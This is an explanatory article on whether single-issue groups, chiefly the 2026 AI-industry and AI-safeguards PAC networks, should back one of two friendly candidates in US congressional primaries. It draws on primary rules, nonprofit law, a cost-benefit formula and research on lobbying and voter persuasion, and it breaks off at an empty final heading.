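# When single-issue technology groups should take sides in primaries

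## What does it mean for an issue group to take sides in a primary?

A single-issue group works on one area of public policy, such as gun rights, the environment or the regulation of artificial intelligence (AI), and judges politicians mainly by what they do about it. In the United States, such groups lobby legislators, and many also try to influence who gets elected. Some of that election work happens in primaries, where parties choose their nominees for the November general election. PaidForPolitics' *Scorecard*, which adds up federal filings, puts outside spending in the 2026 congressional primaries at $777.4 million.

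In a general election, an issue group usually has an easy choice because one candidate is better on its issue. Primary opponents belong to the same party and often hold the same position. The group may then have to decide whether to choose between two sympathetic candidates, meaning candidates whose public records suggest they would mostly vote its way.

### Primary rules and safe seats

Each state writes its own primary rules. The federal Election Assistance Commission's *Primary Election Types* (2025) lists 22 states whose primaries are open to all voters or to those without a party, 13 whose primaries are partly open or partly closed, and ten, plus the District of Columbia, where only a party's registered members may vote. The other five use different systems. So a group that campaigns in a primary is usually talking to a party's most committed voters. *Only a fraction of House seats are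 competitive* (Lopez, 2026) cites an analysis that found primary voters older, wealthier and more ideologically extreme than the general public. The analysis is by Unite America, which campaigns for nonpartisan primaries.

States also differ on what it takes to win. According to Ballotpedia's *Primary election vote requirements by state*, the candidate with the most votes wins the nomination in most states, even with well under half the vote. Texas and several other states, mostly in the South, hold a runoff between the top two if nobody wins a majority. The Texas Tribune reported that Tom Sell, a Republican running for an open House seat around Lubbock in 2026, took 40% in March, more than double any rival's share, and still had to run again in May. A runoff gives outside groups a second chance to decide whether to take sides. American Mission, a super PAC aligned with the AI industry, stayed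 out of the first round and then spent about $579,000 on ads and texts for Sell in the first weeks of the runoff.

California and Washington use a top-two primary, in which all candidates share one ballot and the two with the most votes advance, whatever their party. Alaska does the same but advances four. In a heavily Democratic California district, two Democrats can therefore run against each other in both the primary and the general election, and a group that likes both still faces the same choice in November, when more people vote.

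In a safe seat, one party is so strong that its nominee is almost certain to win the general election, so the primary in effect picks the officeholder. Most House seats are safe. FairVote's *Monopoly Politics 2026* projected the winning party in 81% of them well ahead of the vote, almost entirely from how each district had voted for president. In February 2026 David Wasserman of the Cook Political Report, which rates races, told Lopez that only 18 of 435 House races were toss-ups. Unite America calculated that 7% of voters effectively chose 87% of the House in 2024. Many safe seats have no primary contest either. Sherman (2026), in *Crowning Congress*, counted 147 House candidates who had no opponent in their own party and no serious one in the other, so issue groups had no real choice of candidate in about a third of House seats.

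Calling a seat "safe" is a forecast, though, and the 2026 forecasts were partly wrong. Wasserman had said in Axios' *Supreme Court supercharges the death of competitive districts* (2026) that a gain of 20 seats would now be equivalent to a gain of 40 or 50 in the past. Democrats gained more than 40, according to CBS News' *Democrats have now flipped over 40 House seats* (2026). Political Wire's *Few Republican Seats Were Safe* (2026) quotes a Reuters finding that, shortly after the election, Republicans had yet to win any district Trump had carried by less than 11 points. One upset followed a Texas primary in which Republicans nominated Brandon Herrera, a YouTuber known for gun videos. The Democrat won by eight points in a district that had not elected a Democrat since 2012, according to ABC News' *Here are some of the House seats that Democrats didn't expect to win* (2026). Forty-odd seats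 is about a tenth of the House, so the primary still decided most districts. But a group that considers only its own issue when it backs a primary candidate can help nominate someone who loses the seat.

### What a group can do, from a scorecard to an attack ad

The mildest tool is a scorecard, which grades legislators on how often they voted the way the group wanted on a chosen set of votes. It is neutral as long as every legislator is graded on the same votes, and two reliable allies will get nearly the same grade. Newcomers have no votes to count, so a group that wants to compare them with an incumbent also needs a questionnaire. A group can also use a scorecard to prepare for stronger action. Innovation Council Action, which is backed by White House adviser David Sacks, planned to score lawmakers on their support for President Trump's AI agenda and use the results to decide whom to support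 and oppose, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*.

An endorsement is a public statement that the group prefers one candidate. It costs no money, but it attaches the group's name to the candidate, and voters who trust the group on its issue may take the advice. Neutrality here means endorsing nobody. Voters can easily misread neutrality, because unless the group explains itself, they can't tell whether it likes both candidates or neither.

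The next step is a contribution to the campaign itself. Federal law lets an established political action committee (PAC) give a candidate up to $5,000 per election, and the primary, runoff and general election each count separately. In a House race that costs millions, the check matters mostly as a sign of support. A neutral group gives nothing, or gives both candidates the same amount. An endorsement from a group with many local members may well be worth more than $5,000, so a contribution doesn't always rank above an endorsement.

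Independent expenditures are a much bigger step. A group can spend unlimited sums for or against a candidate as long as it doesn't coordinate with any campaign. American Mission spent about $747,000 through late February on Chris Gober, a Republican seeking another open Texas seat, and accounted for nearly half of all the ad spending on Gober's side, The Texas Tribune reported. One of its ads called Gober a "MAGA warrior" and never explicitly mentioned AI. Such ads are normal because groups pay for whatever message moves primary voters. That is seldom their own issue, so the public learns little about it from the ads. Politicians do notice who paid. Ian Vandewalker of the Brennan Center, who studies money in politics, told the Tribune that heavy spending by an industry makes policymakers at least listen to it and perhaps fear angering it. Equal spending on two rivals would cancel out, so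 a group that wants to remain neutral has to stay out of the race. That gets uncomfortable when its adversaries are spending there, because one of its friends then faces them without its help.

Attack ads are the strongest tool a group can use in a primary. A candidate can forgive a group for running ads that support a rival, but has a more personal reason to remember ads that attack them. When the target is sympathetic to the group's cause, the group is also paying to weaken someone who would have voted its way. The two main AI networks differed sharply in their use of attack ads in 2026. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a page on a site that tracks political money, shows that the Leading the Future network, which wants light regulation, spent 22% of its $37.6 million opposing a candidate. The companion page, Citation Needed's *Public First*, shows that the network favoring AI safeguards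 had spent about 4% of its $23.3 million on opposition by October, all of it against Republicans.

### Which organizations may do what

Few organizations are allowed to use all of these tools. A nonprofit's limits depend on the tax code provision that makes it exempt, as the Congressional Research Service's *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)* explains.

Charities fall under section 501(c)(3), and their donors can deduct what they give. The IRS's *Restriction of political campaign intervention by Section 501(c)(3) tax-exempt organizations* states that they are "absolutely prohibited" from supporting or opposing a candidate for public office. A charity that does so can lose its exemption. It may hold candidate forums and publish voter guides if it favors no one, but the agency also treats biased voter education as a violation. A charity may publish scorecards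 under some conditions, and the IRS's *Published guidance on political campaign activity of 501(c)(3) organizations* lists a 1980 ruling on when it may publish the voting records of members of Congress. The law therefore requires a charity to stay neutral between two candidates who support its cause, whatever strategy it might prefer.

Churches have been trying to loosen this ban, which remains in effect for now. The Christian Post's *Judge rejects IRS agreement to let pastors endorse political candidates* (2026) reports that a federal judge refused to approve a deal for the IRS to stop enforcing the law against churches that endorse candidates. When the case reached an appeals court, the Justice Department largely sided with the churches, according to Accounting Today's *DOJ sides with churches in political speech case* (2026).

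Social welfare nonprofits, under section 501(c)(4), have more room. The IRS lets them do some political work so long as it is not their primary activity, and it may tax what they spend on it. They do not have to name their donors publicly. Labor unions and trade associations have their own paragraphs of section 501(c) and work within similar limits. PACs and super PACs exist to influence elections, and both must disclose their donors. A PAC raises money in capped amounts and may give some of it to candidates. A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited sums but may not give to a candidate. In federal races the result looks like this:

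| Action | 501(c)(3) charity | 501(c)(4) nonprofit | PAC | Super PAC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Publish a scorecard | Yes, if nonpartisan | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Endorse a candidate | No | Yes, if politics is not its primary activity | Yes | Yes |
| Give to a campaign | No | No | Yes, up to a cap | No |
| Run independent ads for or against a candidate | No | Yes, if politics is not its primary activity | Yes, from capped donations | Yes, without limit |

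### How a network combines the forms

Large groups build networks of linked organizations. Leading the Future, which started in August 2025, wants a single, light set of national AI rules to replace state laws. Zac Moffatt and Josh Vlasto run it, and it has a Democratic arm (Think Big), a Republican arm (American Mission) and a 501(c)(4), Build American AI. Its founders copied its design from Fairshake, the crypto industry's super PAC network. Its lead super PAC had raised $75.5 million by the end of March 2026, and Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* traces $75 million of that to four people: Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Anna Brockman, who gave $12.5 million each. Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson of Oklahoma and the Republican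 Chris Stewart of Utah, founded Public First to oppose Leading the Future. Public First wants states to keep their power to regulate AI, whistleblowers to have legal protection, and developers of advanced AI to be required to tell the authorities in advance what they are doing. Its best-known donor is the AI company Anthropic, which gave $20 million.

Public First centers on a 501(c)(4) called Public First Action. It had raised more than $80 million by the end of June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026), and Anthropic had added nothing to its original gift. On these figures, Anthropic supplied at most a quarter of the money, although Citation Needed describes the network as chiefly funded by the company. The public cannot see who gave most of the rest.

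Public First Action passes part of its money to three super PACs. Jobs and Democracy PAC, which Carson leads, backs Democrats. Defending Our Values PAC, which Stewart leads, backs Republicans. The third, Public First, runs no ads and gives money to the other two. By Transformer's figures, the nonprofit had supplied about $15.4 million of the $20.7 million that Jobs and Democracy PAC raised through September. Transformer's *Defending Our Values PAC* shows $7.9 million out of $8.4 million for the same period. With another $1 million to Public First, the total is around $24 million, less than a third of what the nonprofit had raised by June. That leaves most of its money for lobbying, polling and public education, which matters because politics is not allowed to be its primary activity.

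The arrangement has critics on its own side of the AI debate. A super PAC must name its donors, but when a donor is a nonprofit, the nonprofit's own donors can stay secret. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* accepts this secrecy for ordinary issue advocacy but objects to it when the money pays for campaign ads. The legal separation between the groups probably does little to protect the network's reputation. When Public First Action asks for a meeting, a legislator whom Jobs and Democracy PAC tried to keep out of office will know the two are connected.

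### Three situations

Whether a group has a hard choice depends on who is running. Two friendly candidates may be competing for an open seat, where the incumbent is not running again. A friendly incumbent may face a challenger who promises more. Or a friendly candidate may be running against one who opposes the group's position.

Two candidates who support a group's cause most often face each other in races for open seats, because nobody has the advantage of incumbency and several people from the same party run at once. The Green Papers' *119th Congress (2025-2027)* counts 61 open House seats in 2026. One was New York's 12th district, where AI safety groups backed one supporter of regulation against another.

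Incumbents are much harder to beat. In the same count, 298 House members won renomination and 11 lost their primaries. Many groups have a friendly-incumbent rule, a standing policy of backing any sitting legislator with a good record, even against a challenger who promises more. Public First did not follow such a rule in Texas. Representative Julie Johnson had called on the House floor for a regulatory framework for AI. Her challenger Colin Allred, who had held a House seat before her, wanted federal rules that left state laws in place. Jobs and Democracy PAC spent about $400,000 on Allred.

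When one candidate supports the group's position and the other opposes it, the group knows which one it prefers and only has to consider whether that candidate can win and what helping will cost. It needs to decide whether to take sides at all only when both candidates are sympathetic.

Primaries often have five or six candidates and mix these situations. The state's voting rules then affect how much a group risks by staying neutral. Suppose two friends of the group take 33% and 29% of the vote and an opponent takes 38%. If the candidate with the most votes wins, the opponent gets the nomination although 62% of voters chose a friend, and a group that stayed neutral may regret it. If the state requires a majority, the opponent faces the stronger friend in a runoff, so the group can stay neutral in the first round and still help in the second.

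## What does a group gain and lose by choosing between two friendly candidates?

A group that stays out of a primary between two friends can expect either winner to take its calls, and it keeps its money. Backing one of them makes sense only if the group ends up better off than that. One way to set out the comparison is as a sum:

Net gain = D×d − q×r + (1−q)×g + s − c

| Term | Meaning |
| --- | --- |
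| D | How far the group's help raises its candidate's chance of winning |
| d | How much more that candidate is worth to the group than the rival |
| q | The rival's chance of winning, after the help |
| r | The access the group loses if the rival wins |
| g | The goodwill the group gains if its own candidate wins |
| s | The effect on other politicians who are watching, which may be negative |
| c | Money and staff time |

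Access means an officeholder's willingness to meet a group, hear it and work with it. The values d, r, g, s and c can be in any common unit, because only their proportions matter. Nobody can measure them precisely, but the sum is still useful because it separates what the group gains by changing the result from what it loses whether or not it changes the result. The group gains D×d only to the extent that its help changes the result, but it risks r by taking a side, even if its ads change no votes.

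### A worked example

In an invented case, a group likes both candidates for an open seat but thinks its favorite is worth 10 more than the rival. If the rival wins, the group will lose access worth 2. The rival has a 60% chance of winning even after the group has helped its favorite. For now, goodwill, the effect on politicians who are watching, and costs are all zero.

Suppose the group's help raises its candidate's chance of winning by 5 percentage points. The expected gain is 0.05×10 = 0.5 and the expected loss of access is 0.6×2 = 1.2, so the total is −0.7 and the group should stay out. If its help adds 25 points, the expected gain is 2.5 and the total is +1.3. The group breaks even at 12 points, because 0.12×10 = 1.2. When the other terms are zero, the break-even D is q×r/d.

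Keeping q at 0.6 throughout is a simplification, because if 25 points of help leave the rival at 60%, the rival must have started at 85%. If the rival instead starts at 65%, five points of help still leave the rival at 60%, but 25 points leave the rival at 40%, and the total rises to 2.5 − 0.8, or +1.7. The break-even falls to just under 11 points, because help now also reduces the chance that the group will face an offended winner.

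Raising a candidate's chance of winning by 11 or 12 points is a lot to ask of an outside group. In *Update on the Alex Bores campaign*, Eric Neyman (2026) urged readers to donate to Bores, a New York state legislator running for Congress who had written the state's AI safety law, the RAISE Act. Neyman expected a close race and guessed that a $3,500 donation would bring in about five votes and raise Bores' chance by a little over 0.01 percentage points. At that rate, 12 points would cost roughly $4 million, and more after the diminishing returns he also describes. This is one supporter's estimate, not a measured effect, but it shows why c is seldom zero. The group could spend the same money on another race where it has only one friendly candidate.

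Taking sides is much harder to justify if the two candidates are nearly alike. With d at 1 instead of 10, the break-even D is 1.2, and with d at 2 it is 0.6. Neither is possible, because the group's candidate has a 40% chance of winning after the help, so the help can't have added more than 40 points. On these numbers, d has to be at least 3 for taking sides to break even. Even a group with very effective ads should stay out if it barely prefers one candidate.

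The calculation also changes if the candidate is a champion and the group's opponents are attacking them for it. A champion is a politician who writes and pushes the group's bills rather than only voting for them. Other legislators will watch whether anyone helps. If the effect of helping on those legislators is worth 1, the break-even D drops from 12 points to 2. If it is worth more than 2, the group should help even if it is sure the champion will lose anyway.

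| Case (q = 0.6, r = 2, g and c = 0) | D | d | s | Net gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weak help | 0.05 | 10 | 0 | −0.7 |
| Strong help | 0.25 | 10 | 0 | +1.3 |
| Strong help, candidates nearly alike | 0.25 | 1 | 0 | −0.95 |
| Weak help, champion under attack | 0.05 | 10 | 2 | +1.3 |

With more than two candidates, the group has to add up q×r across the friendly rivals. Rivals who oppose its cause add little to the total, because the group has little access to lose with them.

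### Why a champion can be worth much more than a vote

If two candidates would vote the same way, d depends only on what else they would do as legislators. How lobbyists spend their time helps show how large d can be.

Hall and Deardorff (2006), in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, argue that lobbying is mostly free help for legislators who already agree with the lobbyist. This would explain why lobbyists spend most of their time on these allies, which would be a strange way to buy votes or change minds. Legislators who want to influence policy have to draft proposals, negotiate and win over colleagues, and every office has too little time for the issues it cares about. A lobbyist works on only a few issues and can supply research, speeches, head counts and news of what other members are planning. This help makes it easier for legislators to act on the opinions they already have.

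This help produces more work on the issue from some friends than from others. In the simplest version of the theory, it works like extra household income, which the member spends according to existing priorities. Suppose, to invent some numbers again, that a group's lobbyists save each of two friendly offices 100 hours. A member who devotes 30% of the office's time to the issue will put about 30 of those hours back into it, while a member who devotes 3% will put in about 3. Hall and Deardorff think that real lobbying is closer to a matching grant, because an office has to assign its own staff to make use of a lobbyist's idea. That draws more of any friend's time to the issue, but they still expect the strongest allies to respond the most. A group that elects a champion therefore gets the champion's own work, and its lobbying also produces more work on the issue for as long as the champion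 is in office.

Champions are also scarce. Meisels, in *Campaign Agendas and Issue Group Strategy in Congressional Primaries*, studied House members' work on nine issues, including guns, abortion and the environment, over three Congresses. In a given Congress, members sponsored a bill on a given issue about 25% of the time and cosponsored one nearly 85% of the time. Those who cosponsored any typically cosponsored eight. So a group can learn very little from cosponsorship about which of two friendly candidates would champion its issue.

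There are two reasons to be careful about setting d high, though. Hall and Deardorff point out that some members get much more done with the same effort, especially committee leaders and members of the majority party. A lukewarm friend on the right committee could easily be worth more than a champion in the minority. Meisels adds that Congress now passes so little on contentious issues that having an ally in office may be the best many groups can hope for. If so, most of a champion's bills die, and the champion's advantage over a reliable vote shrinks.

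It is also hard to predict which candidate will champion the issue in office. Meisels collected the issue pages of House primary candidates' websites from 2016 to 2022 and compared them with what the winners did in office. Among returning members, those who had campaigned on an issue were almost 10 points more likely to sponsor a bill on it. For freshmen the estimate was about 6 points, too uncertain to distinguish from zero. A newcomer's promise is therefore weak evidence. A law the candidate has already written as a state legislator is better evidence, although Meisels considers it unclear how well state records predict a member's priorities in Congress.

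### Giving for access and giving to change who wins

Groups give to candidates for two different reasons, and the reason affects which gains and losses they care about. Chamon and Kaplan (2013), in *The Iceberg Theory of Campaign Contributions*, borrow a distinction between an influence motive and an electoral motive. A group with an influence motive wants something from whoever holds the office, so it follows an access strategy, giving to incumbents and likely winners to stay on good terms with them. A group with an electoral motive follows a replacement strategy and tries to elect a friendlier candidate.

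There is good evidence that contributions bring access. In the experiment reported in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Kalla and Broockman 2016), a political organization asked 191 congressional offices to meet members who had donated to campaigns, and chose at random which offices to tell about the donations. Senior officials made themselves available three to four times as often when they knew they would be meeting donors. The experiment compares donors with people who seemed to be ordinary constituents, so it doesn't measure r directly. A group that paid for the losing candidate's ads may well start out with less access than either group.

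An access strategist cares mostly about lost access (r) and goodwill (g), and can gain from backing a favorite even when its support doesn't help the candidate win. Suppose the rival has a 10% chance of winning, goodwill is worth 1 and lost access is a loss of 2. With D at zero, the group still gains 0.9 − 0.2, or 0.7. This is why businesses with matters pending before a legislature give so much to candidates who are going to win anyway. It's a poor model for a group that wants to change policy, because by the same reasoning the group would support the favorite even when the underdog is friendlier to its cause.

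A replacement strategist cares about D×d and should spend where the race is close. Chamon and Kaplan predict this for what they call general interest groups, such as unions, the gun lobby and both sides of the abortion debate, which care about issues on which politicians have fixed positions. They checked the prediction against contributions to House candidates from 1984 to 1990 and found that partisan PACs concentrated on close elections, while nonpartisan ones gave mainly to candidates who won easily. But their model puts the two candidates on opposite sides of the issue. In a primary between two friendly candidates, d is smaller, so a close race alone is not reason enough to take part.

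In practice, issue groups mix the two strategies. In Meisels' data, candidates who didn't campaign on an issue received money from its PACs 5.7% of the time, and campaigning on it raised that to more than 9%. Winning a seat raised a newcomer's chance of a contribution from an issue's PACs by 14 points if the candidate had not campaigned on the issue, and by about twice as much if the candidate had. So groups look for committed candidates in the primaries and then give much more to those who win seats. Meisels counts only direct contributions, which the law caps. A super PAC can spend hundreds of times as much on a single race, and it may choose its candidates differently.

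One of Meisels' results should worry groups that depend on champions. Members who had campaigned on an issue were clearly more likely to get money from PACs focused on that issue at the next election, while members who had only sponsored a bill on it saw no clear increase. The estimates are too imprecise to prove that groups reward campaigning more than sponsoring bills, but there is little sign that sponsoring a bill improves a member's chances of getting PAC money.

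### What neutrality costs

Legislators make enemies by writing a law more often than by voting for one. Leading the Future described its campaign against Bores as payback for his work on the AI safety bill and promised to oppose others like him, according to an article on the website of Encode AI, an advocacy group. Neyman argued that the network cared more about frightening other legislators than about beating Bores, and his acquaintances in Washington told him it was working. That is secondhand evidence from someone who was raising money for Bores, but other industries have used their money in a similar way. California's card rooms, a type of gambling business, lost a fight over a bill that they saw as a threat to their existence. They then spent more than $3 million on ads and other campaigning against four candidates, LAist reported. The money came too late to stop the bill, but it could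 make other legislators more reluctant to oppose the industry.

If the group does not back its champion at this point, other legislators can conclude that leading on a bill brings attacks and earns no more support from the group than only signing on. They would then do better to sign on and let somebody else write the bill. If all of the group's supporters reason this way, it will have plenty of votes but nobody to write its bills.

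In the invented example, suppose 20 other legislators are considering whether to take up the cause, and seeing the group abandon a champion makes each of them 1 percentage point less likely to do so. If a champion is worth 10 more than a vote, the group can expect to lose 20×0.01×10, or 2, by staying neutral. That is more than the 1.2 it expects to lose in access by taking sides.

Chamon and Kaplan's theory implies that a group also loses influence if it always stays neutral between friendly candidates. They argue that a group can win a candidate's support without spending anything, by threatening to fund the opponent. In their example, a group gives $2,000 to the stronger candidate and would give the opponent $10,000 if the stronger candidate refused to support it. The stronger candidate then has as much reason to cooperate as if the group had offered $12,000. They think this helps explain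 how the American sugar industry gained more than $1 billion from federal programs in 1998 while its PACs gave only $2.8 million over two years. In a safe seat, the group has to make this threat in the primary. If it always stays neutral there, a friend who votes the right way but does nothing more has nothing to fear. However, Chamon and Kaplan developed the theory for industries that want favors on matters where politicians have no strong views, so the threat probably works less well on an issue where the politician already has a firm position. Threats that nobody carries out also don't appear in contribution records, so those records can't show how often groups make them.

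But taking sides can also send the wrong message, which is why s can be negative. A group that spends heavily and loses may convince other politicians that its support isn't worth much. Neyman expected them to draw very different lessons from a 1% win and a 1% loss, although the two results would be almost the same evidence of anyone's strength. If a group campaigns against a cosponsor of its own bill, other cosponsors also learn that signing on won't protect them, and cosponsors far outnumber champions. Suppose 100 of them each become 1 point less likely to sign the next bill, and a signature is worth 2. The group loses 2, which cancels everything it gained by standing up for its champion. The danger is greatest when the group attacks the cosponsor, and much smaller when it only praises the champion.

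### Will the winner hold a grudge?

Estimates of r depend on how winners treat groups that opposed them. AI safety supporters have argued about this since June 2026, when Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had cosponsored the RAISE Act. Optimists argue that a winner has good reasons to make peace with those groups.

After every election, groups rush to make amends with newcomers they opposed, according to Center for Responsive Politics' *PACs That Backed a Losing Incumbent Are Quick to Make Friends* (2015). Sacramento lobbyists call the resulting checks "make-up money," and CalMatters (2017) found many examples after the 2016 legislative races. In a contest between two Democrats in the Glendale area, the Realtors' association spent nearly $253,000 supporting Ardy Kassakhian, who lost, and then gave $6,800 to the winner, Laura Friedman. She met with the association afterward, as she did with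 many other groups. "I don't feel like I'm holding a grudge," she said, and added that the money wouldn't affect her votes. In San Jose, the Realtors spent more than $483,000 attacking Ash Kalra, then gave him $8,500 after he won and joined the Assembly's housing committee.

A group that sends a check wants peace, but the legislator may not have agreed to it. Few politicians would admit to a grudge in an interview. Tim Grayson, another new member, told CalMatters that he found such offers awkward from groups he didn't know, and he never followed up on one from a lobbyist whose client had backed his opponent. Most of these groups were also businesses and unions that expected to be in Sacramento for decades and had plenty of money to offer.

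Hall and Deardorff offer a better reason for optimism. If lobbying is free help, a winner who cares about the issue loses something by shutting out the people who know most about it. They expect legislators to give access to like-minded groups that have no money or votes to offer, and they cite research showing that congressional offices often call such groups themselves. The winner will also face another primary in two years and would rather not have the group spend against them again. Punishing the group openly could also hurt the winner politically. Northwestern University's *Political retribution doesn't pay* (2025) describes a study in which voters of both parties disapproved of politicians who used their office to punish companies for criticizing them.

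But the winner can also retaliate quietly, because legislators get far more requests for meetings than they can accept, and nobody can prove why a particular group never got one. The winner loses little by doing this if other organizations can provide the same expertise, or if the winner doesn't care much about the issue. A winner who doesn't care much can easily shut the group out, but the group also loses less, because Hall and Deardorff's theory implies that access to a friendly legislator with little interest in an issue produces little work on it. The group would lose most if it were shut out by a committed ally who can get equally good help from somebody else.

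How the group campaigned matters too. Hall and Deardorff think that a small contribution can confirm to a legislator that the group shares their goal, and that its absence may weaken that belief. Spending on a rival presumably weakens it more. An attack ad can destroy it, particularly if the ad portrays a friend of the cause as an enemy, because the legislator then has reason to doubt what the group's lobbyists say afterward. In the invented example, if the winner is ready to make peace, r might fall from 2 to 0.5, and the group would need to add only 3 points to its candidate's chance of winning to break even. If the winner remembers an attack, r might rise to 5, and the group would need to add 30 points.

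Some groups also can't make up with the winner in the usual way, by donating to the campaign. Super PACs and charities may not give money to candidates, so a group that has only those has to offer the winner useful work and hope that the winner wants it.

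## How much can outside groups change the result of a primary?

In the invented example, a group had to raise its favorite's chance of winning by 11 or 12 percentage points to make up for the access it might lose. Whether a group can do that depends on how many votes it can change and how close the race would be without it.

### What happens when campaigns contact voters

The best evidence on moving votes comes from field experiments in which a campaign mails, calls or visits randomly chosen voters, and researchers compare their choices with those of similar voters the campaign left alone. Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, analyzed 49 of these experiments, including nine of their own. In the existing studies of general elections, contact during the last two months raised support for the campaign's candidate by an average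 of 0.13 percentage points, or about one voter in 800 (95% confidence interval −0.29 to 0.55). The nine new experiments also found an average effect of about zero.

Primaries look different from general elections, but the evidence is much thinner. Seven estimates from primaries average 4.5 points, with an interval from −1.4 to 10.4. Kalla and Broockman describe this as a clear effect, although the interval includes zero. The estimates vary widely. In one study, visits by the candidate moved support by 42 points, give or take 37. The two precise estimates are much smaller, at 1.4 points for a mailing and 0.4 for automated calls. The pooling method allows the true effect to differ between studies, which gives the small, noisy ones more influence. Weighting the estimates by precision alone gives an average of about 1.2 points. A group planning a campaign should probably assume an effect between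 1.2 and 4.5 points.

Those are mostly effects on the people a campaign reaches. If a group persuades 2% of the voters it reaches and reaches half the electorate, it moves 1% of the vote.

One of the nine new experiments closely resembles an issue group's involvement in a primary. In 2015 Working America, the community affiliate of the AFL-CIO labor federation, endorsed a candidate in Philadelphia's Democratic primary for mayor, a competitive race for an open seat. Six weeks before the vote, its canvassers went door to door, asked people which issue mattered most to them, and explained how the candidates compared on it. A week later, support for the endorsed candidate was 11 points higher among voters who had heard this pitch than among those who had heard an unrelated one. In the last week of the campaign the estimated gap was 9 points, but it was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.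 Because the experiment tested the endorsement and the conversation together, the effect of the endorsement alone is unknown. Kalla and Broockman also describe Working America as an unusually good canvassing operation.

Most super PACs buy ads instead of canvassing. In a summary of the research for Good Authority, a political science site, Kalla and Broockman say they have the least evidence about television ads. They also note that experiments measure the effect of one more contact, not of a whole campaign. A group with local members can also try to get its own supporters to vote. In the experiments they cite, turnout efforts that drew on psychology research raised turnout by about 2 percentage points, ten times as much as ordinary efforts did.

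### Why the missing party label matters

Kalla and Broockman attribute the difference between general elections and primaries mainly to the party label. In a general election, someone who knows nothing else about the two candidates still knows which one is the Democrat, and few voters now hold opinions that would lead them to abandon their party. A leaflet about taxes or experience gives them little reason to switch. Candidates in a primary share a label, so voters have to choose on some other basis, which a mailing or the name of a group they trust can provide.

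They found some support for this in North Carolina in 2016, where canvassers left voters leaflets about two races. The leaflet about a nonpartisan race for the state supreme court raised support by about 9 points. The leaflet about the race for governor raised it by less than 4, which could have been chance. The difference between the two effects could also have been chance, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

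The explanation implies that a group has more influence when voters know little about the candidates. An additional ad adds less when voters also get information from news coverage and rival ads. An endorsement from a popular president can also give voters much of the information that a party label would. Outside groups also face weaker competition in low-profile primaries. According to Axios' *How AI, crypto and AIPAC are ending political careers* (2026), only the two parties' main super PACs can match the biggest outside spenders, and they rarely spend large sums in primaries.

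### From votes to a chance of winning

Moving votes matters most when the race is close. Suppose a group can forecast the margin between its favorite and the rival, and the real margin follows a bell curve around that forecast with a standard deviation of 10 points, so that about two-thirds of results land within 10 points of the forecast. The 10-point figure is an assumption and would be smaller in a well-polled race. Suppose also that the group persuades 2% of voters to switch from the rival to its favorite. Each switch takes a vote from one side and adds it to the other, so the margin moves by 4 points.

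| Forecast margin without help | Chance of winning without help | Chance with help | Gain (D) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 points behind | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.3 points |
| 10 points behind | 16% | 27% | 12 points |
| Even | 50% | 66% | 16 points |
| 10 points ahead | 84% | 92% | 8 points |
| 20 points ahead | 97.7% | 99.2% | 1.5 points |

In the earlier example, the better candidate was worth 10 more than the rival, and lost access was worth 2. With those values, and leaving out the cost of the campaign, moving the same 2% of voters justifies taking sides in the even race but not for a candidate who is 10 points behind. The underdog's chance of winning rises by 12 percentage points, but the underdog is still likely to lose, and the group would then have offended the winner.

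### Groups behind winning candidates

Experiments can't show what happens when a group builds a candidate's whole campaign. In the *Online Appendix* to their study of House nominations, Bawn, Brown and colleagues (2022) looked for such support in 53 open-seat primaries in 2013 and 2014 in which the nominee had a real chance of reaching Congress. They call a campaign "anchored" if one group or party gave it enough help to make it viable. That help could be $250,000 in contributions, many volunteers, or an agreement among several organizations to unite behind one person. The median winner spent $715,000, so $250,000 was a lot of money for a primary in those years.

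Of the 53 winners, 40 (75%) were classified as anchored and another three as probably anchored. The anchor was a group such as a union, a profession or a business sector for 25, and some form of party organization for the rest. Buddy Carter, a pharmacist who won in Georgia, got about 44% of his money from pharmacists, their businesses and their associations. In Pennsylvania's 13th district, unions united behind Brendan Boyle, who won, although three other candidates also supported unions. The unions faced the same choice as any issue group with several sympathetic candidates in a race.

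Bawn and colleagues mostly had the resources to examine only the winners' campaigns, so the 75% doesn't show how much an anchor helps. If three-quarters of the serious losers also had an anchor, winners were no more likely than losers to have one. The researchers acknowledge that strong candidates attract support as well as benefit from it. The six winners without an anchor included two millionaires who paid for their own campaigns and a former governor, which suggests that candidates with money or fame need a group least. A group probably helps most by making an unknown candidate viable early in the race, and an experiment run in the final weeks would miss that effect.

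### Why win rates mislead

Groups like to publish the share of their candidates who won. That share is weak evidence of their influence, because they often back people who are already winning. In the bell-curve example, a candidate 20 points ahead wins 97.7% of the time without help. A group that picked 26 such candidates and spent nothing would expect about 25 to win.

By early July 2026, Leading the Future had backed 28 candidates, according to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they're spending on elections* (2026). Of these, 25 had won their primaries, two were still waiting to vote, and one, Jesse Jackson Jr., had lost. Public First had backed candidates in 11 races and won every one except Bores'. Fortune (2026) reported in late June that the two sides of the AI debate had opposed each other only in New York's 12th district, so neither network had faced opposition from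 the other side in its other races up to that point.

Nobody has published a full list of how close each of these primaries was beforehand, but some of the candidates Leading the Future backed seem to have been likely winners already. It got involved in the Texas runoff only after Tom Sell had finished far ahead in the first round. Fox News reported that Leading the Future's network would spend $1.5 million on three candidates in reliably Republican House districts. President Trump had already endorsed two of them, Aaron Flint in Montana and Chris McGowan in Iowa.

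Molly White's *Election results*, a tracker of technology money, covers 88 seats in which crypto and AI super PACs spent $133.8 million during the primaries. The spenders achieved their goal in 80 of them, or 91%, but only 72% of the dollars went to the winning side. So the groups failed more often where they spent more, as one would expect if the expensive races were the close ones. Part of the gap comes from races with money on both sides, where some of it had to go to the loser.

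### The AI networks' record in 2026

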